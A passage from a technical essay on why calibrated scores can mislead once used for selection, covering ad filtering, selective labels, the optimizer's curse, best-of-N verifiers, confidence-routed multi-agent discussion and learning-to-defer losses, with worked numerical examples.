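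If the system predicts a 50% click rate for both ads, it shows both, and their average click rate is 40%. Recalibrating to 40% removes the second ad, because 2 × 0.4 is less than 1, and the remaining ad has a click rate of 70%. Recalibrating to 70% brings the second ad back, and the cycle repeats. No prediction that leads the system to show an ad is calibrated.

In another of their examples, a calibrated prediction exists but leads to bad decisions. With numbers filled in, it has 21 ads with the same predicted click rate, and showing an ad costs 1:

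| Ads | Actual click rate | Bid | Prediction needed to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 1.9 | about 53% |
| 10 | 0% | 1.8 | about 56% |

A prediction of 50% is calibrated, but only the first ad appears, and its expected value is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. A prediction of 54% adds the ten ads that users always click, for a total value of 9. The ads shown now have an average click rate of 95%, so the prediction is 41 points too low. Raising the prediction to 95% would also show the ten ads that nobody clicks.

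Both examples work because ads with the same prediction have different click rates, and their bids carry some information about the difference. McMahan and Muralidharan proved that if the bid and the query add no information about the click rate beyond the prediction, one set of predictions is both calibrated and best for the auction. They consider this condition strong but not unrealistic, and suggest testing it by randomly changing the mix of ads.

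Microsoft's correction is less prone to such cycles because it recalibrates after the filter and before the auction. Cycles are still possible, and the filters and the model also change over time, so Somani and colleagues recommend refitting the correction periodically.

Even when repeated recalibration converges, the resulting correction can be bad. *Naive calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2026) describes an entrepreneur who estimates the revenue of possible projects and carries out those that seem worth their cost. The true revenue of each project is a random number between 0 and 1. Her estimate is exactly right with probability p and is otherwise another random number from the same range. She corrects her estimates by subtracting the average amount by which past estimates were too high, but she has records only for projects she carried out.

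If p is 0.5 and a project costs 0.4, she should accept every estimate above 0.3. Her estimates are right on average over all projects, but the high ones tend to be too high, and those are the ones in her records. She ends up subtracting 0.13 from every estimate and accepting only those above 0.53. The error arises partly because she applies the same correction to every estimate. A correction that varies with the estimate, such as isotonic regression, could avoid it.

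### Labels only for the cases let through

Microsoft could obtain relevance judgments for ads that its filter removed, but many organizations learn the outcome only for cases they let through. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where a court can observe whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them.

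A lender can still recalibrate its scores on the loans it has granted, but those loans may provide little information about the applicants it refused. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering this problem while consulting on small loans. Repayment records showed whether the AI system was right when it was stricter than the loan officers, but there were no such records for loans it would have approved and an officer had refused.

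Retraining on accepted cases can make a model's predictions worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example that can be read as a lender with two groups of applicants, all of whom would repay. The lender accepts only the smaller group, 10% of the total. Its model has a single parameter, which raises the predicted repayment rate of one group as it lowers that of the other. Each accepted applicant repays, so retraining pushes the predicted repayment rate of the other 90% towards zero. The paper's remedy assigns each refused applicant a range of possible repayment probabilities and trains against the worst case, which keeps the error within a limit that shrinks as the ranges narrow.

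Medical tests create a similar problem. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms which patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. Among patients who had undergone an invasive heart examination, the models' AUROC was 0.740 to 0.770. Among patients who had not, the researchers checked the predictions against serious cardiac events within 30 days, and AUROC was 0.381 to 0.478, worse than chance. These events are only a rough substitute for a missed diagnosis, but the researchers' explanation also accounts for the reversal. Patients with a normal electrocardiogram usually get the examination only if something else worries the doctor, so among examined patients a normal electrocardiogram can look like a sign of disease.

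Evaluators can correct for missing labels by giving more weight to labeled cases of kinds that rarely get labeled. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, explain that this requires every kind of case to have some chance of getting a label and selection to depend only on recorded information. Evaluators cannot tell from the data whether the second condition holds.

Randomization can correct the bias that arises when a model's advice determines which cases get labels. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, considered a model that advises doctors to skip laboratory tests with predictable results. If doctors follow the advice, only the uncertain tests produce labels, and in simulations the model's apparent AUROC fell below its actual value by up to 20%. The researchers proposed withholding the advice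 at random, for example in 5% of the cases where the model would give it, and counting each of those cases 20 times. The weighted estimate recovered the model's actual performance.

A hospital can run a few unnecessary blood tests, but a court could hardly release defendants at random. Without such randomization, evaluators may have to settle for a range of possible results. D'Amour describes a method for calculating how an AI system would perform if every case that only the system would accept turned out badly, and how it would perform if they all turned out well.

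## A verifier that picks the best of many answers

In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to one question, a verifier estimates how likely each one is to be correct, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. A verifier that is calibrated on single answers can be far too confident about the answers it selects. This can happen without a separate filter like the one at Microsoft, which damaged a calibrated score by using information that the score lacked.

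### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied people who estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero, the estimate for the chosen option will be too high on average. This happens because an error that raises an option's estimate also makes that option more likely to be picked.

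Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Compare the chosen option with the one that is truly best. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high and a true value no higher, so

estimate − true value (chosen option) ≥ estimate − true value (best option).

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the left-hand side, the overestimate for the chosen option, must average zero or more.

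If all the options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the winning estimate is too high by 0.85 on average with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. This bias is worst when many options are close. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) point out in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that an option far ahead of the others needs little correction, since it would win whatever the errors were.

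The choice itself may be perfectly good. In his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse is in the over-optimistic estimate, not the decision.

Some calibrated estimates avoid the curse. An unbiased estimate is right on average across options with the same true value, while a calibrated estimate is right on average across options with the same estimate. Suppose the true values of four options come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each estimate adds an independent error from the same distribution. The raw estimates are unbiased, but an option with an estimate of 2 has an average true value of only 1, because high estimates tend to include positive errors. Halving the estimates calibrates them. The highest raw estimate averages 1.46 and the true value of that option averages 0.73, so the halved estimate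 is still right on average after selection.

This works because each halved estimate is the average true value given all four estimates, and the choice depends only on those estimates. According to Ben-Haim's summary, Smith and Winkler recommend computing such averages with Bayes' rule and choosing the option with the highest average. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) simulated 10,000 experiments and confirmed that these estimates stay unbiased after selection when the assumed distribution of true values is correct. Ben-Haim objects that people often have no good source for that distribution.

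Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the curse in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the system adopted the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a small set of test questions. With 16 test questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on other questions. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points. For a single round, their model gives the average overestimate as

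κ × e² / √(s² + e²),

where s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true values, e is that of their independent measurement errors, and κ is 1.03 for four candidates. With s = e = 1 this gives 0.73, as in the example above.

Shrinking the winners' measured advantages brought them within 0.6 points of the actual average, down from 5.0. But acceptance rules that allowed for measurement noise did not produce better final instructions than adopting every apparent improvement. When all candidates have equally noisy scores, shrinkage doesn't change which one comes first.

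### Easy and hard questions

A verifier's score can match the average accuracy of all answers that receive that score, but be wrong once the scores of the other answers to the same question are also known. An invented example shows how this makes selected answers less reliable.

Half the questions are easy and half are hard. The verifier gives an answer either a high or a low score, with these probabilities:

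| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an answer gets a high score | 80% | 20% |
| Accuracy of answers with high scores | 90% | 40% |
| Accuracy of answers with low scores | 70% | 10% |

With one answer per question, four-fifths of the high scores belong to easy questions. High-scored answers are therefore correct 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% of the time. The same calculation gives 22% for low-scored answers. If the verifier reports these two figures as its scores, it is perfectly calibrated.

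Now the system generates several answers to each question and returns one with the highest score, choosing at random among ties. With four answers, an easy question has at least one high-scored answer 99.8% of the time, and a hard question has one 59% of the time. Hard questions now account for 37% of the high-scored answers the system returns, up from 20%, and accuracy at that score falls to 71%. With 16 answers, nearly every hard question has a high-scored answer too.

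| Answers per question | 1 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned answers with a high score | 50% | 79% | 99% |
| Accuracy of returned answers with a high score | 80% | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy of all returned answers | 51% | 59% | 65% |

Selection raises overall accuracy from 51% to 65%, but a score of 80% now overstates the chance of being correct by 15 points. Both effects occur because 16 attempts at a hard question almost always produce a high-scored answer. That answer is correct 40% of the time, up from 10% without selection but still well below its score of 80%.

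The advertising filter's covariance formula also applies here. With four answers per question, the system returns 74% of the high-scored answers to hard questions but 31% of those to easy questions, where they usually compete with other high scores. Selection therefore favours answers whose scores are too high.

A system that abstains below 75% confidence would accept all the high-scored answers. Their scores imply that one in five would be wrong, but with 16 answers per question, about one in three would be.

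### Top scores from unrelated questions

Selecting high scores does not cause this problem if every answer belongs to a different, unrelated question. Suppose the system takes one answer to each of four randomly drawn questions and returns only the one with the highest score. If that score is high, the question it belongs to still has an 80% chance of being easy, because the other three scores give no information about that question. The answer is correct 80% of the time, which matches its score.

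The same is true of a system that answers 1,000 unrelated questions once each and keeps the 100 answers with the highest scores. High scores are more common among the answers it keeps, but the accuracy at each score stays the same. Scores for competing answers to the same question are different because they show how difficult that question is.

### Measurements on real verifiers

Zhuang and colleagues measured this effect with nine verifiers, including their own StartLux-Decision models and four chat models, mostly on arithmetic and reasoning problems. The fall from 92% to 78% accuracy mentioned earlier came from their 9-billion-parameter verifier. At scores of 80–90%, it was underconfident before selection and overconfident after choosing from 32 candidates.

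The researchers then calibrated the verifiers on single answers and had them choose from 16 candidates. The verifiers were overconfident about the answers they selected in 111 of 113 combinations of a verifier and a model that generated the answers. In all 126 runs where the researchers varied the number of candidates, more candidates meant a larger calibration gap.

Zhuang and colleagues also proved that accuracy at a given score cannot rise as the number of candidates grows, provided that two conditions hold:

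- Among answers with the same score, those to easier questions are correct at least as often.
- Easier questions tend to get higher scores.

The proof also assumes that the candidates are independent given the question's difficulty, and that no two scores tie. If an answer wins with a score of s and the system adds another candidate, the answer still wins only if the new candidate scores below s. This is less likely on an easy question, where scores are generally higher. Each added candidate therefore shifts the winners at score s towards harder questions, and by the first condition these winners are correct no more often than before.

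The conditions need not hold for every verifier. A verifier might give high scores to elaborate wrong answers and score answers to harder questions higher. The second condition would then be reversed, and adding candidates would raise accuracy at a given score or leave it unchanged.

To check the first condition, the researchers used the average score of the competing answers to estimate how easy a question was. Among answers that the 9-billion-parameter verifier scored at 80–90%, 75.6% were correct when that average was low, 93.4% when it was intermediate and 98.3% when it was high. This fits the condition, although the average is only a rough measure of difficulty.

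### Calibrating the selected answer

These differences suggest a repair, which is to use the competing scores to correct the winner's score. In the easy-and-hard example with four answers per question, the number of high scores makes a great difference:

| High scores among the four answers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the returned answer is correct | 43% | 65% | 87% | 90% |

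The uncorrected score is 80% in all four cases, so ordinary recalibration could not distinguish them. A system that abstains below 75% would answer 79% of the questions using this score, with 71% accuracy. Using the corrected probabilities, it would answer only when at least three of the four scores were high. That would reduce the share of questions answered to 42% and raise accuracy to 88%.

Zhuang and colleagues take this approach in their method, policy-aware calibration. They run the complete system, including the selection step, on labelled questions and record which returned answers are correct. For best-of-N selection, they fit a logistic regression that predicts correctness from the answer's score, the average score of all the candidates, N and log N. They then use isotonic regression to adjust the predictions to match how often the answers were correct.

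They also prove that, as with the ads, scores stay calibrated after selection if they already account for everything the information used in selection reveals about whether an answer is correct. The halved estimates avoided the optimizer's curse for the same reason. A fitted correction meets this condition only approximately, because it uses only the average of the competing scores and is estimated from a limited number of examples.

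The researchers tested the method in 184 settings, covering best-of-N selection and several ways of sending uncertain questions for further reasoning or to a larger model. With ordinary calibration, average confidence ranged from 11.7 points below accuracy to 20.5 points above it. Policy-aware calibration narrowed the range to between 2.7 points below and 2.1 points above.

The correction depends on labelled questions similar to those the system will receive. When the researchers applied corrections to datasets not used to fit them, confidence was still up to 6.1 points too high. A competitor average of 70% may indicate a fairly easy question on one dataset and a hard one on another. Zhuang and colleagues warn that developers may also need to refit the correction after changing the number of candidates, the model that writes them, or the share of questions sent for further reasoning.

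### Thresholds that miss their target

Developers may want a guarantee that at most 5% of accepted answers are wrong. To certify a threshold, they can test it on labelled answers and compute an upper limit, allowing for chance, on the error rate among the answers it accepts. For example, if none of the accepted answers are wrong, they need at least 59 of them to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%.

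Zhuang and colleagues certified thresholds in this way on single answers, then applied them to the best of 16. The error rate exceeded 5% in 44 of 67 combinations of generator and verifier. When they certified the thresholds on selected answers instead, the error rate was within the target in all 67. With 32 candidates, on datasets not used in their training, the StartLux verifiers had error rates of 7.6% to 10.1% with the original thresholds and 3.5% to 4.3% with the new ones.

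Similar problems arise when a system decides how much effort to spend on a question. The StartLux models with a reasoning mode answer immediately if their initial confidence is at least 90%. Otherwise they write out their reasoning before giving a final probability. Zhuang and colleagues tested twelve models with this kind of rule. For eleven of them, answers given after reasoning were correct less often than other answers with the same final confidence. The initial doubt reflected a difficulty that the final confidence did not fully account for. On tasks where reasoning helps a great deal, answers given after reasoning can instead be correct more often than others with the same final confidence.

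A guarantee for the whole system can hide this. Suppose that 90% of accepted answers are immediate, with an error rate of 2.5%, and 10% come after reasoning, with an error rate of 27.5%. The overall error rate is 5%, but anyone whose question needed reasoning gets a far less reliable answer. Something similar happened with the 4-billion-parameter model on a set of difficult questions in Chinese, where ordinary thresholds for a 5% error target let through reasoned answers that were wrong about 27% to 28% of the time. When the researchers certified the two kinds of answer separately, no threshold for the reasoned answers qualified, so the system accepted none of them.

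### Telling answers to the same question apart

Best-of-N selection improves the returned answer only if the verifier scores good answers to a question higher than bad ones. The usual measures of confidence don't test this directly, because they pool answers to many questions.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, give the example of a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. It gives every answer to an easy question 95% confidence and every answer to a hard question 5%, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. If half the questions are of each kind, its AUROC is also high, at 0.95. But all answers to the same question have the same confidence score, so the score is useless for choosing between them.

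When a verifier's scores reflect only how difficult a question is, picking the highest-scoring answer can raise confidence without improving accuracy. In a variant of the easy-and-hard example, answers to easy questions are correct 86% of the time and answers to hard ones 16%, regardless of their scores. The verifier still gives high scores to 80% of answers to easy questions and 20% of answers to hard ones, so it is calibrated on single answers if it reports 72% confidence for high scores and 30% for low ones. Choosing the best of 16 answers raises the average confidence of the returned answers from 51% to 71%, but their accuracy stays at 51%.

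Taubenfeld and colleagues propose a measure called within-question discrimination. It compares each correct answer with each wrong answer to the same question and counts how often the correct one has the higher confidence. Random confidence scores would get about 50%.

They compared this measure with ECE on nine language models and four sets of mathematics and reasoning questions. Each model answered every question 30 times. They used the confidence scores to weight a vote among these answers, and the answer with the largest total weight became the final one. They obtained the scores in four ways. In the first two, the model stated its confidence, either as 0 or 1 or as a number from 0 to 100. In the third, the score was the probability that the model assigned to the text of its response, adjusted for length. In the fourth, called P(True), the model judged its answer as 0 or 1, and the score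 was the probability it assigned to 1.

| Confidence score | ECE | Within-question discrimination | Answers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Response probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The last column compares the weighted vote with an ordinary vote, in which every answer counts equally. With P(True) as the weight, ten answers did as well as 18.6 answers in an ordinary vote, which is 46% fewer. The best calibrated score gave the smallest reduction. Ranking the four methods by within-question discrimination gives the same order as ranking them by this reduction, but four methods are too few to establish a general rule.

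The researchers calculated ECE after temperature scaling, so the comparison accounts for simple errors of scale. A score of 0 or 1 still has only two possible values after scaling. Those values can match average accuracy well, but they provide little basis for choosing among 30 answers.

Unlike in best-of-N selection, the numerical values of the scores matter in a weighted vote. Doubling the differences between scores can let one confident answer outweigh several doubtful ones. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore converted the scores into weights with a softmax whose temperature they tuned for the vote. At a very high temperature all answers count equally, and at a very low one only the most confident answer counts. The weights that work best in a vote need not be calibrated probabilities. Tuning the temperature raised the saving with P(True) from 32% to 46%.

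### Agents that compete to speak

The distinction between calibration and choice also appears when several AI agents discuss a problem. In one common design, each agent privately proposes an answer with a confidence score, and the most confident agent speaks next. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026), Jiang, Zheng and colleagues examined discussions of 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems among three copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

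The agents stated an average confidence of 79%, but only 52% of their answers were correct. Isotonic regression on held-out problems reduced ECE from 0.278 to 0.008. AUROC hardly changed, going from 0.721 to 0.720.

Recalibration made thresholds much more useful. Before it, a threshold of 70% confidence kept 75% of answers, and 59% of those were correct. Afterwards, the same threshold kept 14% of answers, and 91% of those were correct. Raising the threshold on the original scores would have had nearly the same effect.

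Recalibration could do little to improve the choice of speaker. Picking the most confident agent selected a correct answer 49.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for picking at random. Even choosing a correct answer whenever one was available would have reached only 54.9%, because the agents' answers were usually all correct or all wrong.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to predict which answers were correct. The model's AUROC was 0.806, much higher than that of the agents' own confidence, yet the model selected a correct answer only 49.9% of the time. Its most informative input was the number of rounds the discussion had lasted. That number helps distinguish easy problems from hard ones, but it is the same for all the agents competing for a turn.

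Google's Gemma 4 31B gave worse results. On mathematics, its most confident agent was right 36.2% of the time, compared with 47.4% for a random choice. On biology questions, the figures were 39.9% and 45.5%. Confidence on the mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.440, so higher confidence was, if anything, a sign of a wrong answer. Isotonic regression still reduced ECE from 0.443 to 0.001, probably by giving most answers almost the same score, since it cannot assign lower scores to more confident answers. The resulting scores would be calibrated but nearly useless for choosing between answers, much like Model A's.

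Jiang and colleagues did not rerun the discussions with recalibrated scores. With Gemma, choosing the speaker at random worked better than trusting the agents' confidence, so recalibration might have helped by accident if it created many ties and the system broke them at random.

### Selection that finds a model's blind spots

The optimizer's curse can occur even without random errors or differences in difficulty. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that it can arise because a model has the wrong form (misspecification).

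In their example, an organization chooses a treatment level between 0 and 1. With illustrative numbers, the benefit rises steadily from 0 to 100 as the level goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops back to 0 at a level of 1. The organization has unlimited data on randomly chosen levels and fits a straight line through zero. The line predicts a benefit of 99.5 times the level and explains 96% of the variation in the data. The average gap between prediction and outcome is only about 1.2 points.

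The line rises across the whole range, so the organization picks a level of 1. It expects a benefit of 99.5 and gets 0. The large errors lie in the top 1% of the range, where they barely affect the model's average accuracy or calibration, but maximizing the prediction selects a level there. A common safeguard against the optimizer's curse is to choose the level with one half of the data and estimate its benefit with the other. It fails here because both halves produce the same line.

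Bastani and colleagues call this model well calibrated. Under a stricter definition, which requires stated and actual values to agree at every level of the prediction, it is only nearly calibrated, because its highest predictions are badly wrong. A verifier could fail in the same way if it were accurate on ordinary answers but gave very high scores to a rare type of wrong answer. If one answer in a thousand were of this type, the verifier's calibration would hardly change, but with 256 candidates per question, about 23% of questions would have at least one such answer.

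The researchers also simulated assigning refugees to 43 locations in the United States, using data in which no assignment could raise expected employment. Models trained on these data still predicted that choosing the best locations would raise employment by around 60%. Published studies that used similar methods had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation does not prove that those gains were false, and one of the research teams has since confirmed gains with a method that doesn't rely on a model's predictions.

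That method takes the refugees whose actual location matches the one the new policy would have chosen and applies the kind of reweighting used for selective labels. It is imprecise when there are many locations, because few refugees match. A verifier is easier to test, because a developer who has questions with known answers can run the whole selection process and check every answer it returns.

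## Classifiers trained to hand cases to an expert

A system that can pass cases to a human expert has to compare two sources, unlike a verifier, which compares answers from the same model. It therefore has to estimate the expert's chance of being right as well as the classifier's. In learning to defer, developers train one model both to classify each case and to decide whether the expert should answer instead. The training data contain the correct label and the expert's answer for each case.

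### When to defer

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out the formulation that most later work builds on. The system loss counts mistakes, whoever makes them:

system loss = 1 if the classifier answers and is wrong, or if the expert answers and is wrong; otherwise 0.

Suppose that on a given case the classifier's best label is correct with probability p and the expert's is correct with probability q. The expected loss is 1 − p if the classifier answers and 1 − q if the expert does, so the system should defer when q is greater than p. This is Chow's rule with the expert's error rate as the penalty for abstaining. For example, if the classifier has a 60% chance of being right and the expert has a 50% chance, the classifier should keep the case.

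### Deferral as an extra class

Training cannot minimize the system loss directly because it jumps between 0 and 1, which gives the network no hint about which small change would help. Developers therefore minimize a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferral as one more class. With ten labels, the network produces eleven scores, and a softmax turns them into eleven outputs that add up to one. Let s_k be the output for label k and d the output for deferral. The loss on one case is

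−log(s for the correct label) − log(d), with the second term included only if the expert was right.

To find the minimum, let p_k be the true probability of label k. The expected loss on the case is

−(sum of p_k × log s_k over all labels) − q × log d.

The weights p_k add up to 1, so together with q they add up to 1 + q. Dividing by 1 + q turns the weights into probabilities and the loss into an expected logarithmic score. That score is a strictly proper scoring rule, so the best outputs equal the divided weights:

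s_k = p_k / (1 + q) and d = q / (1 + q).

All the outputs have the same denominator, so d is the largest exactly when q is greater than every p_k. The system then correctly defers. Dividing d by 1 − d gives q, the expert's chance of being correct, because 1 − d = 1 / (1 + q). For example, if the best label has a 70% chance of being correct and the expert has an 80% chance, the outputs are 0.39 and 0.44, and 0.44 / 0.56 recovers the 80%.

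### An expert who is right 150% of the time

An expert's accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the deferral output d should never exceed 0.5. But a softmax output can take any value between 0 and 1, and a trained network never exactly reaches the minimum of its training loss. If d = 0.6, the expert's implied accuracy is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, or 150%. No label can then have an output above 0.4, so the system defers, which may still be the correct decision.

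In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and 20% of the time on the other five. For 39.4% of the test images, a network trained to defer to this expert implied that the expert's accuracy was above 100%. After they capped these values at 100%, the network's estimates of the expert's accuracy had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 7.58% and were overconfident.

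The formula also magnifies small errors in d when the expert is good. Raising d from 0.10 to 0.12 raises the estimate from 11% to 14%, but raising it from 0.48 to 0.50 raises the estimate from 92% to 100%. Using d itself as the estimate doesn't help, because even a perfect expert gets only 0.5. In one of Verma and Nalisnick's tests, using d this way gave an ECE of 37%.

The surrogate therefore gives both the right decision and the right probability at its minimum. Away from the minimum, errors that preserve the order of the outputs can still make the probability badly wrong. This matters only if the probability is used for something other than choosing between the classifier and one expert. Suppose a hospital asks for a second opinion whenever the first radiologist has less than a 90% chance of being right. If the estimate were 100% but the actual chance were 75%, the hospital would not ask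 for a second opinion when it should.

### Separate yes-or-no questions

Verma and Nalisnick instead use a one-vs-all loss, which replaces the single softmax with separate yes-or-no questions. With ten labels there are eleven questions, one for each label (such as "is it a cat?") and one about whether the expert is right. A logistic function converts each score g into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), and the loss adds up a logarithmic penalty for each question. Each penalty is a strictly proper scoring rule, so at the minimum each output is the true probability. The deferral output is therefore q, and it cannot exceed 1. The drawback is that the label probabilities need not add up to 1, so a network could give "cat" 80% and "dog" 70% for the same image.

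On the CIFAR-10 test, the one-vs-all loss reduced ECE from 7.58% to 3.01%. The researchers also tested skin-lesion diagnosis, with a simulated expert who used patient details that the classifier didn't have. The distance between the distributions of the expert's predicted and actual error rates was 8.0 with the one-vs-all loss and 26.7 with the softmax loss.

System accuracy was about the same as with the softmax loss, or better, on skin lesions, galaxy images and hate speech. On CIFAR-10, the advantage was largest when the system kept only 20% to 30% of the images, and Verma and Nalisnick suspect that better calibration caused it. The comparison can't confirm this, since changing the loss also changes the classifier.

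### Another meaning of "calibrated"

Papers on surrogate losses often use "calibrated" in a different sense. They call a loss calibrated if minimizing its expected value for any single case also produces the best decision. This property doesn't guarantee that a trained network's predictions are right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, use the word in both senses. They prove that a softmax loss for several experts is a calibrated surrogate, then show that the probabilities it produces are poorly calibrated.

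### A softmax that stays in range

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, argue that the problem comes from the loss being symmetric rather than from the softmax. A symmetric loss treats all its outputs alike, so it must allow any of them to approach 1, as an ordinary label's probability can. The deferral output, however, should never exceed one half, because higher values imply an expert accuracy above 100%. The researchers proved that every symmetric loss used in this way has the same problem, with or without a softmax. Capping the impossible estimates at 100% doesn't solve it, because they are still overconfident and nobody knows which lower value to use.

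Their asymmetric softmax computes the label probabilities from the label scores alone. For the expert it uses

expert's probability = b / (b + S),

where b is the exponential of the deferral score and S is the sum of the exponentials for all labels except the top one. If a is the exponential for the top label, that label's probability is a / (a + S). The two formulas have the same form, so the expert's probability is higher exactly when b is greater than a, and neither can exceed 1.

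For example, let a = 6, S = 4 and b = 15. The original softmax gives d = 15 / 25 = 0.6, which implies an expert accuracy of 150%. The asymmetric version estimates the expert's accuracy at 15 / 19, or 79%, and the top label's probability at 60%. The loss applies one logarithmic penalty to the label probabilities and another to the expert's probability.

Cao and colleagues compared the losses on three datasets. On CIFAR-100, a simulated expert was right 75% of the time on 60 of the 100 classes and guessed on the rest. ImageNet-16H has answers from real people. Expected calibration error (ECE) is measured on the estimates of the expert's accuracy.

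| | Original softmax | One-vs-all | Asymmetric softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100: ECE | 18.70% | 6.10% | 5.58% |
| CIFAR-100: system error | 24.05% | 22.81% | 22.48% |
| Hate speech: ECE | 3.95% | 1.73% | 1.53% |
| Hate speech: system error | 8.65% | 9.64% | 8.06% |
| ImageNet-16H: ECE | 22.92% | 11.57% | 8.13% |
| ImageNet-16H: system error | 15.08% | 14.17% | 12.59% |

The asymmetric softmax did best throughout, but calibration and accuracy did not always improve together. On hate speech, the one-vs-all loss more than halved the ECE of the original softmax but made more errors.

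Total error can also hide a weak classifier. When the simulated CIFAR-100 expert was 94% accurate, the original softmax had an error rate of 18.7%, slightly below the asymmetric version's 19.3%, but it deferred 60% of the images, compared with 15% for the asymmetric version. When the researchers limited deferral to 10% of images, the original softmax's error rate rose to 59%, and the asymmetric version's rose to 23%.

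Symmetry probably doesn't account for all the miscalibration. Cao and colleagues also tested a symmetric one-vs-all loss, which should have the same fault as the original softmax. Its ECE was 1.77% on hate speech and 11.68% on ImageNet-16H, almost the same as for the asymmetric one-vs-all loss. It was clearly worse only on some other datasets, such as CIFAR-10H, where its ECE was 2.46% against 0.95%.

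### Dividing the work

A simpler approach is to train a classifier and a model of the expert separately, then defer to whichever is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag object that the classifier then cannot adapt to the expert. Suppose the expert is always right on 60 of 100 cases and guesses on the other 40. A small classifier trained on all the cases might get 70% right in both groups. The system then defers the 60 cases to the expert, classifies the other 40, and gets 60 + 28 = 88 right. A classifier trained only on those 40 might get 95% of them right, which would raise the total to 60 + 38 = 98.

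To encourage such specialization, Mozannar and Sontag add a parameter α to their loss. It multiplies the classifier's penalty on cases that the expert got right, so a value below 1 makes those cases matter less. The price is that the minimum no longer gives the right decision. If the expert's mistakes are unrelated to which label is correct, the estimated accuracy of the expert becomes

q / (1 − (1 − α) × q).

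With α = 0.5, an expert who is right 60% of the time appears to be right 86% of the time, and the system defers even when the classifier has an 80% chance of being correct. Mozannar and Sontag nevertheless got better results by tuning α. Accurate probabilities and a good division of labour conflict here, but only because the classifier is too limited to do well on every case. Under the same assumption about the expert's mistakes, a developer could reverse the formula to correct the estimate of the expert's accuracy, then compare it with the classifier's probability.

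### Several experts

With several experts, the system must also decide which one to ask. In the softmax loss, each expert gets a separate deferral output. If the experts are right with probabilities q_1, q_2 and so on, the minimum is

d_j = q_j / (1 + sum of all the q's),

and the estimate for expert j is d_j divided by one minus the sum of all the deferral outputs. An error in one output therefore affects the estimates for everyone. Suppose two experts are right 80% and 60% of the time. The correct outputs are 0.333 and 0.25, which leaves 0.417 for the labels. If the network raises the first output to 0.40 at the labels' expense, the first estimate becomes 0.40 / 0.35, or 114%. The second becomes 0.25 / 0.35, or 71%, although the second expert's output has not changed.

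Verma and colleagues tested for this with four simulated experts. One always guessed, while the accuracy of the other three rose from 20% to 95% on half the classes. The calibration error for the guessing expert rose almost in step with the others' accuracy under the softmax loss, but not under the one-vs-all loss, which has no shared denominator.

Better calibration did not always lead to better decisions. As the number of experts increased from 4 to 20, ECE stayed at about 2% with the one-vs-all loss and 4.5% with the softmax loss. The one-vs-all system was more accurate with up to 12 experts, but at 20 the softmax system was the most accurate despite its worse calibration.

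They also used the estimates to choose a group of experts who would vote. A simple rule included far too many experts, particularly with the softmax loss. A more elaborate rule, tuned on labelled cases, worked well with both losses. In one test, the softmax loss was slightly better when two to five of the ten experts were reliable.

More recent work has found that additional experts can make the whole system worse. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, simulated experts on dog breeds for ImageNet, each with a different specialty. The best possible system could only gain from having more of them, but these were the error rates:

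| | 4 experts | 20 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 42.74% | 48.00% |
| One-vs-all | 45.77% | 66.56% |
| Softmax with PiCCE | 42.10% | 41.32% |
| One-vs-all with PiCCE | 42.41% | 42.25% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing denominator. With 20 experts who are each right 80% of the time, the denominator is 17, so a label with a 90% probability gets an output of 5.3% and one with a 10% probability gets 0.6%. The labels are still in the correct order, but the gap between them has shrunk from 80 percentage points to less than 5, which makes the best label harder to learn.

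The remedy, PiCCE, rewards only one expert per case, the one with the highest score among those who were right. The denominator is then 1 plus the probability that at least one expert is right, so it can't exceed 2. PiCCE also reduced errors with real human experts on two sets of medical images.

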